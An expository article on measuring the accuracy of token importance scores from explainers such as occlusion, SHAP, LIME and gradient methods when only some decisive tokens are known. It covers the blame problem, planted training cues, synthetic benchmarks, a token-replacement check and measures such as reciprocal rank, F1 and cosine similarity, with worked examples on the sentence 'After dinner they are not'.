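# Measuring the accuracy of AI explanations when only part of the ground truth is known

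## Importance scores, ground truth and what accuracy means

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning research that tries to make a trained model's outputs understandable to people. Much of this work uses methods called explainers, which assign a number to each part of the input, such as a word, a pixel or a table column. Each number, called an importance score, estimates how much that part contributed to a given output.

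Explainers often disagree. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single prediction can have many competing and even contradictory explanations. A user choosing among them would like to compare each one with the true contributions. For most models nobody knows all of these, but often somebody knows a few, for instance that the word "not" must have affected how a sentence continued. How much can we learn about an explanation's accuracy from the few contributions we know?

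### From a sentence to a list of scores

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words: "grandpa" may enter the model as "grand" and "pa". From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule then picks one, either the likeliest or a random draw from the likeliest few. The program appends the pick to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. For a prompt x and generated tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole output is therefore a product with one factor for each step:

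p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

*Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses the sentence "After dinner they are not" twice. It first leaves the sentence unfinished to show how a cut-off turns scores into a short list of words. Later it completes the sentence with "hungry" and pairs it with "After dinner, none of them is hungry". In this second use, it treats the negation as the decisive token, meaning a token that one knows or expects, before running any explainer, to have driven the prediction. If the model's next word is "hungry", this expectation is reasonable, because without "not", people who have just eaten are more likely to be "full" or "tired".

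The simplest explainer removes one token at a time and records what happens to the output. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, writes the score of a token xᵢ as

r(xᵢ) = f(x) − f(x without xᵢ)

where f is the model's probability for the output in question, here "hungry". With made-up probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

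| Token removed | Probability of "hungry" | Importance score of the token |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.30 | |
| After | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| dinner | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| they | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| are | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| not | 0.06 | 0.24 |

On these figures, "not" ranks first and "dinner" second. A weakness of the method is that removing a word can break the grammar, as in "After dinner they not". Harbecke warns that a model may react to the broken grammar rather than to the missing word.

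Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts other explainers into a handful of families by how they compute scores. Shapley methods, the best known of which is SHAP, add a token to many different subsets of the other tokens and average the resulting changes in output. This matters when words act jointly. For example, "not" may have little effect on "hungry" when "dinner" is missing from the text. Gradient methods compute how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a token. LIME fits a simple model to the large model's behaviour around one input and derives the scores from that simple model. Some researchers also use attention weights, which a model uses internally to combine information from different tokens, although *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*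 (2026) repeats a common warning that these need not reflect what a token contributed.

Under any method, a score has a definite meaning only once someone has specified which output it explains and which tokens may receive a share. Nguyen (2026) makes this point about models that write longer texts in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*. Suppose a model is translating "The dog is black" and has already produced "Le chien est". Those French words are now inputs to the next step. An explanation of "noir" may credit them, because they help determine which word is likely to come next, or it may credit "black", which supplies the meaning. Either can be correct, depending on what the explanation is meant to show. On 120 factual questions, Nguyen found that when every token was eligible, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution, more than the 25%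 that went to the question itself.

This difficulty doesn't arise with the dinner sentence because it involves a single step. The quantity to explain is the probability of "hungry", all five prompt tokens are eligible, and the model has generated nothing yet.

### Accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of an n-token input can be written as a list of scores, e = (e₁, …, eₙ). The ground truth is a second list, g = (g₁, …, gₙ), of each token's true contribution. Accuracy is the agreement between the two lists, and an accuracy measure is a formula that quantifies it.

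*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of ground truth about a feature's contribution. One concerns the process that generated the data and names the features that determine the right label. The other concerns the model and names the features that influenced its prediction, even if the model relied on a spurious pattern. In the dinner sentence, "not" belongs to the first kind because, given how English and meals work, it makes "hungry" a sensible ending. It belongs to the second only if the particular model's probability for "hungry" depended on it. The two kinds usually agree in a good model, which is why people confuse them.

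*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to humans. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024) found that authors give the same criterion different names and use different criteria interchangeably; some write "accurate" where others write "faithful". Here, accuracy always means agreement with a stated ground truth. An accurate explanation is therefore also faithful if that ground truth is complete and describes the model, but merely plausible if it records what people expect.

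Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose explanations can be plausible without showing why the model gave its answer. The system highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, since a sensible-looking explanation would signal a correct answer. But they would also wrongly believe that the highlighted words had led the model to its answer, when the system had picked them at random. On the dinner sentence, such a system might highlight "dinner" and "not". Most readers would find this explanation plausible, but it would contain no information about why the model chose "hungry".

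That case is fictional, but *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed with trained classifiers that people can accept an explanation that leaves out the gender terms a prediction relied on.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that an evaluation of faithfulness should not use human judgements or human-provided labels at all, because these carry assumptions about what the model should have done. Harbecke similarly argues that a model can make a wrong prediction for reasons no expert would select, and that a correct explanation would then have to disagree with the expert. This is a serious problem for grading explainers by whether they find "not", because the grade measures plausibility if the only reason to expect "not" at the top is that a competent speaker would have relied on it.

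An earlier experiment suggests that this worry arises in practice. In *SyntaxShap*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), who also wrote the position paper, gave the language model Mistral 7B pairs of unfinished sentences that differed in a negation. In 90 of the 267 pairs, about a third, the model predicted the same next word for both sentences, even though the negation changed the meaning. For example, it completed both "A mom is a" and "A mom is not a" with "super". The negation may still have shifted the probabilities without changing which word was most likely.

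The second part of the same experiment is harder to interpret. The authors picked out 22 sentences in which the model's next word ignored the negation, such as "A father is not a father", so a human reader would expect "not" to receive a low score. In more than 80% of these cases, the authors' own explainers ranked the negation as the most important token. The authors conclude that faithful explanations need not match human expectations, and their explainers did do well on tests of faithfulness. But the explainers may also have been wrong about these 22 sentences. This can't be settled without independent knowledge of what the model had used, which nobody had.

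### What partial ground truth contains

Complete ground truth about a model is rare because we can only learn what a token contributed by changing or removing it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that, on natural data, the replacement can introduce artefacts or produce an input unlike anything in the training data. They therefore build artificial datasets that allow clean removal. For ordinary text, we usually have only partial ground truth, which sorts an input's tokens into three groups.

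The first group holds the tokens known to matter. In the dinner sentence, "not" belongs to this group if there is reason to believe that the model used it. Researchers can also create such tokens. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a protocol by Bastings and colleagues, who plant artificial cue words in the training data, verify that the trained model relies on them, and then check whether explainers rank them near the top. The verification step provides knowledge about the model, whereas human annotation would only provide knowledge about the text.

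The second group, tokens known not to matter, is often empty. The clearest examples come from images. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a study of image explainers, uses a constructed dataset of filled and empty circles, squares and triangles pasted onto busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The background carries no information about the shape, so an explainer that assigns importance to the background has made an error. This assumes, reasonably, that a model trained on such images ignores the background. The assumption fails for photographs of birds, because many species appear mostly against one kind of scenery and a model may well use it. Running text is more like the bird photographs. Even a seemingly harmless word, such as "They" in the dinner sentence, would need evidence to be placed in this group, and a low score from an explainer does not count because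 the explainer is what is being tested.

Everything else is unlabelled. For "After dinner they are not" that means "After", "dinner", "they" and "are": four tokens out of five.

A token that the ground truth doesn't label may still be important. This is easy to forget in practice, because once a spreadsheet has a 1 beside "not", it is tempting to enter 0 beside every other word, and each 0 then looks like evidence that the word is unimportant.

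An explainer that gives "dinner" a high score may be right, but a grader who had entered a 0 for the word would mark it down. Most people, asked why the sentence ends in "hungry", would mention the meal as well as the negation. When Amara and colleagues use the sentence to illustrate the effect of a cut-off, the words that remain are "dinner" and "not". They also write that decisive tokens should be both necessary and sufficient for the prediction. Taken literally, "not" isn't sufficient, since it gives a model no reason to bring up hunger unless something else introduces food.

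Another of their examples has the same feature. In "My grandmother is a loving individual, however she also tends to be", they mark "loving" as decisive because replacing it with "strict" should change what follows. Yet "however" appears in both versions, and a model that goes on to name a contrasting trait presumably used it. Swapping one word tests only the effect of that word, so it doesn't show whether the model also used the words that stayed in place.

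### The problem as posed in 2024

Amara and colleagues describe this situation in their position paper, which lists 17 challenges for explaining generated text: six in building datasets, four in designing explanations and seven in evaluating them. Two of the evaluation challenges directly concern accuracy.

They call the first "limited ground truth." Text classification already has collections of human-annotated evidence. For text generation, they propose constructing sentences in which the next word is predictable and the decisive tokens are known, so that these tokens can serve as the ground truth. They acknowledge that nobody knows what scores the remaining tokens should have, and that an evaluation confined to the decisive tokens ignores the rest. They suggest that practitioners might compare the decisive tokens and the others separately, and they ask for new strategies that would cover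 the whole sentence, but they do not work out either idea.

The second challenge is to decide what counts as good enough. Amara and colleagues mention three ways to estimate accuracy when the decisive tokens are known. The first is to check that these tokens rank high among the scores. The second is to write the prior knowledge as a list of ones and zeros and compute its cosine similarity (a measure of how far two lists of numbers point in the same direction) with the explanation. The third is to check that the decisive tokens score above a threshold chosen in advance. These methods can disagree. In the table above, "not" has the highest score of all five tokens, so it passes the first check, but its score of 0.24 would fail the third with a threshold of 0.3. It would pass with a threshold of 0.2, and there is no basis in the sentence or the model for choosing one over the other.

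When several methods are available, the paper states that "it is imperative to justify the chosen method". It also calls on practitioners to establish a more rigorous and systematic procedure for evaluating accuracy, particularly when only part of the ground truth is known.

The demand is sensible, but Amara and colleagues give no evidence of how much it matters. They did not score a set of explainers in the three ways and compare the rankings, and they do not say what an adequate justification would contain. Their wider call for a benchmark of purpose-built sentences has since been partly answered by *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik and Bastian, 2026), which presents a new explainer and a curated dataset for evaluating explanations of generated text. More labelled sentences help with the first challenge but not the second, because somebody still has to choose the formula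 that turns the labels into a score.

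## Where the known evidence comes from, and whether the model used it

Researchers have decided which tokens to label 1, as known evidence, by using people's judgement, rules of grammar, cues planted in training data, formulas that generate whole datasets, and models simple enough that their workings can be read directly. These sources differ in how many tokens they cover and in whether they describe the data, the people who read it or the model.

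### Words that people mark

*ERASER* (2019) collects language datasets for tasks such as judging sentiment and answering questions. Each includes rationales, stretches of text that human annotators marked as supporting evidence. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) describes the annotators' task. For one set of commonsense questions, they saw the prompt "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" and highlighted the words that justified the correct answer. The annotators were explaining why the answer is right, but a model may reach that answer in a different way.

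A word highlighted by an annotator is evidence about people's reasoning. Unhighlighted words remain unlabelled, because an annotator who has marked enough to justify the answer has little reason to mark more. *ERASER* measures agreement with these human rationales (plausibility) separately from whether an explanation reflects what the model used (faithfulness).

### Words that grammar picks out

Grammar gives firmer labels. After "Many teenagers were helping", the word "themselves" is possible and "herself" is not, because "teenagers" is plural. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, built a procedure on this kind of knowledge. Their sentences came from *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), which contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence, differing in at most one vocabulary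 item. Crowd workers checked a sample, and their majority vote agreed with the intended label 96.4% of the time.

Yin and Neubig chose 12 of the 67 sets and wrote rules that software can apply. For a reflexive pronoun such as "themselves", the rule marks the noun the pronoun refers to. For a verb, it marks the subject, and for a noun after "this" or "those", it marks that determiner. This produces a list with a 1 for each marked token and a 0 for the rest, which they compared with several explainers' scores.

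The grammar behind these labels explains why the model should prefer "themselves" to "herself", but not why a pronoun comes next at all. Yin and Neubig therefore explain the choice between a target word and a foil, the word the model might have produced instead. In their example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". A common gradient method usually gives most credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which helps explain the "-ing". It doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying", for which "dog" is the relevant word.

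Even for the narrow question, the zeros are unreliable. In "Many teenagers were helping", the rule marks only "teenagers", but "Many" and "were" are also plural. A model could choose "themselves" based on either word, so an explainer that credited "were" might be correct.

One of the rules seems wrong even as a description of English. The word "ever" generally needs a word like "not" before it, and the pair "Even these trucks have often slowed" and "Even these trucks have ever slowed" tests this restriction. Yin and Neubig's rule marks "Even" as the evidence, but if we delete "Even" from both sentences, the one with "often" is still fine and the one with "ever" is still wrong. The sentence with "ever" is wrong because it lacks a word like "not", and a list of scores for the words present can't show that a word is missing.

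The labels reflect the rules of the language, which a model may not follow. Warstadt and colleagues offer indirect evidence on whether GPT-2 does. They tested whether it gives the acceptable sentence of each pair the higher probability. Guessing would succeed half the time, and GPT-2 succeeded on 99.6% of the pairs for pronoun agreement, 93.3% for determiner-noun agreement, 89.0% for subject-verb agreement, and 78.9% for words like "ever". These percentages cover whole categories, of which Yin and Neubig used only a part, but they suggest that the labels are much more reliable for some rules than for others. When a model prefers the wrong sentence, we have no reason to expect a correct explanation to rank the marked word highest.

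*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) later applied the same rules to six language models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The labels are the same for all six, although the models may use different words to make their predictions.

### Cues planted in the training data

Researchers can get labels that describe a model by training it to depend on a chosen token and then checking that it does. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this with text classifiers. They sampled film reviews and Wikipedia comments from existing datasets, inserted artificial tokens that occur nowhere else, and set each label according to the token, regardless of what the text expressed. In the simplest version, a text containing "#0" gets label 0 and a text containing "#1" gets label 1. In harder versions, the token counts only when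 another special token is also present, or the order of two tokens decides the label. The added examples made each dataset 20% larger.

The researchers then trained two copies of each classifier, one on the enlarged dataset and one on the original, and tested both on texts that all contained a cue. Across nine test sets, the copies trained with cues had an accuracy of at least 99.7% for BERT and 99.8% for the older LSTM design. The copies trained without cues scored 50%, which is chance. Since the rest of the text contains no usable information about these labels, a classifier that gets nearly all of them right must be using the cue.

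This is good evidence about the model, and it supports ranking the cue first, but not scoring every other word 0. The same classifiers' accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so they could still use words like "wonderful". When "wonderful" appears beside a cue for the negative label, it may still slightly raise the probability of the positive label. Bastings and colleagues also ran tests in which the cue always contradicted the original label, so that it had to outweigh the text, and obtained very similar results.

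The drawback of planting a cue is that the knowledge applies only to a model trained for the purpose. Someone given a finished language model can't plant a cue in it without training it further. An explainer that finds the cue "#0" may also do worse on evidence spread over a whole sentence.

### Generated data and the blame problem

A formula can generate an entire dataset. If a label depends on five columns of a table and the other fifteen hold random numbers, the designer knows the role of every column and seems to have complete ground truth. But the formula describes how the labels arose. To use it as a reference for explanations of a trained model, one has to argue roughly as follows:

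1. The labels depend on feature A.
2. The model predicts the labels well.
3. The model therefore uses A.
4. A correct explanation of the model gives A a high score.
5. This explainer gives A a low score, so it is inaccurate.

The weak point is the inference that the model uses A, because a model can also predict well from another feature that is correlated with A. An explainer that correctly reports that other feature then scores lower than one that wrongly reports A. According to a survey page by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the central assumption of evaluations that take their ground truth from a dataset is that a model that predicts accurately does so for the intended reasons.

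Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, uses the term "blame problem" for cases where an explanation scores poorly and we can't tell whether the explainer or the model is at fault. One of his examples comes from OpenXAI, a benchmark that generates clusters of points and specifies which features matter for each cluster. For one cluster, the reference gives no importance to the horizontal feature. But the trained network's nearest decision boundary separates that cluster from its neighbours by this feature, so the benchmark would mark an explainer wrong for correctly reporting it.

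Researchers had met the same problem earlier with graph neural networks, whose inputs are nodes joined by links. They often plant a small pattern in a larger graph, train a network to detect it, and expect explainers to highlight it. Faber and colleagues criticised this practice in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). As *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their argument, a network may learn to output one class by default and detect only the pattern that signals the other, it may need only part of the pattern, or it may be poorly trained. A trivial method, such as highlighting a node's nearest neighbours, may also score well despite having no connection to the network's reasoning.

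*DT+GNN* (2022) shows the first two of these happening in a network built from decision trees so that people can read what it learned. The task was to tell graphs containing a five-node "house" from graphs containing a ring. The network learned to recognise houses and classified everything else as a ring. No part of the ring was therefore evidence, and an explainer that highlighted it would have matched the planted truth but misdescribed the network. In another dataset, where the ring was attached to a balanced binary tree, the network could tell the ring from the tree by the number of links nearby nodes had, without tracing the whole ring.

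A further difficulty arises when a network uses only part of a pattern and other parts would also have been enough for its prediction. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) notes that comparing an explanation with only one of several correct references can make a good explainer look weak. Faber and colleagues responded with three new benchmark datasets, and *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) followed with a generator designed to avoid redundant patterns, trivial solutions and weak networks. These designs remove known ways for a network to ignore the planted pattern, but they can't rule out every other way, so they don't establish that a given network used it.

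### One instance, several references

Akhavan Rahnama argues for taking the ground truth from an interpretable model, whose calculation anyone can read. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the products to get the logarithm of the odds of the class, so each product is that feature's share of the output. This ground truth requires no assumption about what the model learned, so if an explainer's output differs from it, the error is in the explainer.

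He compares this proposal with the alternatives on a small case. The data come from Y = 2x₀ − x₁, with some noise, and a logistic regression learns to predict the class. He draws the resulting references as arrows but doesn't print the learned weights, so the numbers below are made up. Suppose the weights are 3 and −1.8 and the intercept is zero. The instance to explain has x₀ = 0.5 and x₁ = 2, and the dataset averages are 0 and 2.

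| Source of the reference | x₀ | x₁ | Feature ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the generating formula | 2 | −1 | x₀ |
| Weights of the model | 3 | −1.8 | x₀ |
| Weight times value | 1.5 | −3.6 | x₁ |
| Change in probability when the feature is set to its average | 0.08 | 0 | x₀ |

The derivative describes the data and would be the same whatever the model had learned. (Akhavan Rahnama prints it as [1, −1], which has the right signs but omits the factor of 2.) The weights describe the model, but they are the same for every instance. Akhavan Rahnama objects that they explain the model as a whole rather than this prediction. The products of weight and value differ from instance to instance, and they reverse the ranking here because x₁ is large. Setting a feature to its average gives x₁ no importance because x₁ already has its average value in this instance. In his run with a thousand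 instances, that procedure gave x₁ no importance for most of them, even though the model's decision boundary depends on it.

He concludes that the products are the most reliable reference for logistic regression. That is reasonable for a feature whose zero means something, such as a word count, but less convincing for a temperature. If someone records x₁ as the distance from its average, the instance's value becomes 0 and its product changes from −3.6 to 0, yet the model makes the same predictions once its intercept is adjusted for the shift. Reading the ground truth from the model therefore shows what the model computes, but a person still has to choose the baseline for measuring contributions.

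Akhavan Rahnama himself raises the larger objection that success on logistic regression may not carry over to the models explainers were built for, which people can't read. The sum of separate terms in logistic regression contains no joint effects, such as "not" mattering only when "dinner" is present, and joint effects are a large part of why other models are hard to explain.

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) provides some evidence for this worry. It tested five explainers on neural networks trained on generated tables. When the generating formula was linear, LIME ranked the features almost as well as the best method, with a rank correlation of 0.70 with the reference. This fell to 0.36 when the formula contained squares and sines, and to 0.23 when features acted jointly, which is consistent with LIME's use of a linear model around each input. SHAP declined much less, from 0.64 to 0.51 and 0.47,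 so a test on the linear task alone would have placed LIME above SHAP, the wrong order for the harder tasks. This is only indirect evidence about interpretable models, because the networks were never linear and the references came from the generating formulas, but it shows that how explainers compare can depend heavily on how simple the test is.

### How the frameworks of 2026 connect the reference to the model

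Synthetic benchmarks published in 2026 handle the blame problem in different ways. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, the study with shapes on *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds, relies on data designed so that using the background wouldn't help the model. This design doesn't establish which part of a triangle the model used.

Katakam's tables have 20 columns, of which 14 or 15 are pure noise, and the reference comes from the generating formula. He computed all scores only on the test examples that the networks classified correctly (between 84% and 92%), because a network that gets the answer wrong may have used other features.

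A network that gets the answer right may have used other features too, and Katakam's figures give a reason to suspect this. The labels contain random noise, yet the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so they must have fitted some of that noise. They could have used the irrelevant columns to do so. On the task with squares and sines, SHAP assigned 41% of its importance to these columns. The benchmark counts all of this as error, but some of it may correctly reflect what the network had memorised.

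DFKI's survey cites a stricter recommendation to keep only predictions that are both correct and confident. This would probably change little here, because Katakam's networks had an average confidence of about 0.99 on correct predictions and about 0.94 on incorrect ones.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take the reference from the trained model itself. Their framework extends FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. To measure how much the wings contributed, they remove them, show the model the wingless bird, and record the drop in its output. This is the same subtraction that gave the scores for the dinner sentence.

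The FunnyBirds training data include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird resembles images the model was trained on. The 2026 framework applies the same idea to silhouettes, curves traced around their outlines, and tables whose features take values on a fixed grid.

One of the models in these tests, the classifier for the outlines, performed poorly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of only 0.63. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because the reference records what the model responds to, whether or not the response is sensible. They are right on this point, and it makes their reference an advance over those that come from the data.

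The reference still depends on the particular kind of intervention used to produce it. For the tables, the intervention lowers a feature by one hundredth of its range. A gradient also measures the response to a tiny change, so an explainer that returns the gradient nearly reproduces the reference by construction. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure of overlap, and the next best explainer scored 0.78. On the silhouettes, where the intervention removes a whole body part, the gradient scored 0.38. The tasks and models also differ, so we can't attribute the entire gap to the intervention. But the 0.98 is only weak evidence that gradients explain tables well in any broader sense.

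A designer can also change the model instead of the reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes work by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, who penalised a model during training whenever its output responded to features that people had marked as irrelevant. This could help fill the group of features known not to matter, which is otherwise often empty. Like planting cues, it requires control over training.

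### Replacing the decisive token

For a trained language model and ordinary text, a simpler check is to replace the supposedly decisive token with another that fits the grammar but should change the continuation, then compare the model's probability for the original next word before and after. In "After dinner they are not", one could replace "not" with "all". If the probability of "hungry" falls from 0.30 to 0.08, the model's prediction depended on which word was there, which gives the label "decisive" some support. If the probability hardly changes, the example should be dropped, because an explainer that ignores "not" might be correct.

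The check needs only one extra run of the model per example. It works better with probabilities than with the predicted word, because a check based on the predicted word would discard all 90 of the Mistral 7B pairs in which the negation left that word unchanged, including any in which it had shifted the probabilities.

When the label concerns a choice between two words, the comparison should include both. Yin and Neubig define such a score for an erased token, and it carries over directly to a replaced one. With x for the original text, x′ for the text after the replacement, t for the target word and f for the foil, the score is

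[p(t | x) − p(t | x′)] − [p(f | x) − p(f | x′)]

If the replacement also raises the probability of "full" from 0.05 to 0.25, the score is (0.30 − 0.08) − (0.05 − 0.25) = 0.42. This is larger than the 0.22 drop for "hungry" alone because the replacement also raised the probability of the foil, "full".

For grammatical labels, suitable replacements already exist. Some of the *BLiMP* pairs keep the noun and change the determiner, as in "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought those chair". Researchers can cut both sentences off before the noun and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "chair".

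A probability almost never stays exactly the same, so researchers have to set the smallest change that counts. A strict threshold leaves fewer examples but better-supported labels. The number of examples dropped is also informative, because if half the examples fail, the supposed ground truth largely reflected what people expect of English rather than what the model used.

Passing the check with a large drop for "not" doesn't show that "not" mattered most, because replacing "dinner" might have caused a larger drop. It also doesn't show that the other words were unimportant. Part of the drop may come from the new word, since "all" has associations of its own. Trying several replacements helps to separate this effect from the effect of removing "not". The check also favours occlusion explainers, because it is the occlusion method from the dinner example, applied to a single token with a substitution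 instead of a deletion. If an evaluation keeps only the examples with a large change, it keeps those in which an occlusion explainer is likely to give the decisive token a high score.

A failed check is even harder to interpret. Akhavan Rahnama discusses a photograph of an indigo bunting that a model still classifies as a bird after someone blanks out the bird's body. He attributes this to the model's unreliable predictions on altered images, not to a mistake by the explainer, which had marked the body as important. But the model may instead have identified the bird from what was left. In that case its prediction was reasonable, and the body may still have contributed to the original prediction.

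Duplicate evidence of this sort is common in language. Changing "teenagers" to "teenager" in the earlier example "Many teenagers were helping" leaves two other signs of a plural, "Many" and "were", so the model may still predict "themselves" with nearly the same confidence. The check would then drop the example, even though the model may well have used "teenagers" in the original sentence.

A model might output 1 if feature A or feature B is present, and 0 otherwise. When both are present, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so a test that removes one feature at a time finds neither important. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) studies datasets built from such rules and distinguishes two references for them. The minimal reference contains the smallest sets of inputs that are enough for the answer, here A alone or B alone. The maximal reference contains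 every input that carries relevant information, here A and B together. An explainer that reports only A is correct by the minimal reference and incomplete by the maximal one, but scoring it against a label that names only B would count it as wrong.

Replacing several words together can expose duplicates. If the model still predicts "themselves" after each single replacement, but not after "Many teenagers were" becomes "One teenager was", then it was using at least one of the three words, though we can't tell which. This method works here only because we can see which words duplicate each other. Without that knowledge, we would have more than a million combinations to try for a prompt of 20 tokens.

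## The measures of accuracy and what each one rewards

Suppose that "not" in "After dinner they are not" has passed the replacement check. To grade an explainer on this sentence, we still need a formula that turns its five scores and our one label into a number. Here are three invented explanations, each with scores that add up to 1:

| Explanation | After | dinner | they | are | not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
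| A | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

A's scores are nearly equal, with "not" barely ahead. B puts almost all the weight on two words, with "dinner" first. C's scores are also fairly even, but "not" clearly stands out. Which one is most accurate depends on the formula.

As before, e = (e₁, …, eₙ) is the list of scores for n tokens. The labels form a second list, b, with a 1 for each of the m decisive tokens and a 0 for every other token. Here b = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The zeros mark unlabelled tokens, but several formulas below treat them as tokens that don't matter.

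The score of a useless explainer is also a helpful baseline. The calculations for this sentence use a random explainer, which divides a total of 1 among the five tokens, with every possible division equally likely.

### Measures that use only the order

The simplest measure sorts the tokens from highest to lowest score and looks up the position of the decisive one. "Not" has rank 1 in A and C and rank 2 in B. If several tokens are decisive, researchers usually take the rank of whichever comes first. The mean reciprocal rank averages the inverse of this rank over N examples:

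mean reciprocal rank = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N) / N

On this one sentence, A and C score 1 and B scores 0.5.

Taking the inverse of the rank gives first place a lot of weight. Falling from first to second lowers the score by 0.5, while falling from fourth to fifth lowers it by 0.05. The plain average of the ranks treats both falls as equal, so the two measures can order explainers differently. Suppose one explainer ranks the decisive token first in one sentence and ninth in another, while a second explainer ranks it third in both. The first has the better mean reciprocal rank (0.56 against 0.33) but the worse average rank (5 against 3).

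A random explainer is equally likely to put the decisive token in any position. With five tokens, its expected reciprocal rank is therefore

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5 = 0.457

which may look respectable to a reader who assumes that chance is near zero. With 20 tokens it is only 0.18, and with two decisive tokens among five it is 0.64. A mean reciprocal rank of 0.45 is thus slightly worse than chance on one set of sentences and far better than chance on another.

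Rank doesn't depend on how far ahead a token is, so A's lead of 0.02 counts as much as C's lead of 0.11. The order of the tokens below the first decisive one doesn't affect rank either.

The measure must also specify how to rank negative scores, which many explainers give to tokens that made the output less likely. If an explainer returned (0.05, 0.10, 0.02, 0.03, −0.80), "not" would come last when sorted by score and first when sorted by absolute value. Sorting by absolute value would give full marks to an explanation that has the direction of the effect backwards.

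Another approach looks only at the k highest-scoring tokens:

precision = decisive tokens among the top k / k

recall = decisive tokens among the top k / m

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With k = 1, A and C have an F1 score of 1 and B has 0. With k = 2, all three have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. No explainer could score higher than 0.67, because one of the top two tokens must be unlabelled. The random explainer's expected F1 score is 0.20 for k = 1 and 0.27 for k = 2. With k = 5, every explainer scores 0.33, because the top five tokens are the whole sentence.

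Average precision removes the need to choose k. It takes the precision at the rank of each decisive token and averages these values:

average precision = (sum of the precisions at the ranks of the decisive tokens) / m

With one decisive token, average precision equals the reciprocal rank, so reporting both for the dinner sentence gives the same number twice. With more labels, the two can differ because average precision also depends on the ranks of the other decisive tokens. In a 20-token prompt with two decisive tokens, an explainer that ranks them first and last has a reciprocal rank of 1 and an average precision of 0.55. An explainer that ranks them second and third has a lower reciprocal rank, 0.5, but a higher average precision, 0.58.

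All of these measures penalize B for ranking "dinner" above "not", which is unfair if the model did rely more on "dinner".

### Measures that use the size of the scores

The dot product multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results:

e · b = e₁b₁ + e₂b₂ + … + eₙbₙ

Since b contains only ones and zeros, this is the sum of the decisive tokens' scores. B now comes first with 0.40, followed by C with 0.29 and A with 0.22. The random explainer averages m/n, which is 0.20 here.

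The dot product depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score doubles the result without changing what a reader learns from the explanation. To compare explainers that use different scales, researchers first have to rescale the scores, for instance so that their absolute values add up to 1. The result also does not depend on how the total is divided among the decisive tokens. With two decisive tokens, scores of 0.60 and 0 give the same result as 0.30 and 0.30.

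A threshold test passes an explanation if the decisive token's score is at least τ, a value chosen in advance, and fails it otherwise. At τ = 0.3 only B passes, at 0.25 B and C pass, and at 0.2 all three pass. The random explainer passes with probability (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is 24%, 32% and 41% at these three thresholds.

Rescaling can also change whether a token passes a threshold. In the occlusion example, "not" had a raw score of 0.24 and failed a threshold of 0.3. The five raw scores add up to 0.45, so its rescaled score is 0.24/0.45 = 0.53, which passes. A fixed threshold also becomes harder to meet as texts get longer, because an equal share of the total falls from 0.20 with five tokens to 0.05 with 20. A later section discusses how to set a threshold.

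Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two lists, where the length |e| is the square root of the sum of the squared scores:

cosine = (e · b) / (|e| × |b|)

This gives 0.22/0.448 = 0.49 for A, 0.40/0.681 = 0.59 for B, and 0.29/0.458 = 0.63 for C. Multiplying all of an explainer's scores by a positive constant doesn't change the result, so this measure avoids the dot product's problem with scale. The random explainer averages about 0.35. An explainer that gives every token the same score, and so explains nothing, gets 1/√5 = 0.45, which is only slightly below A's 0.49.

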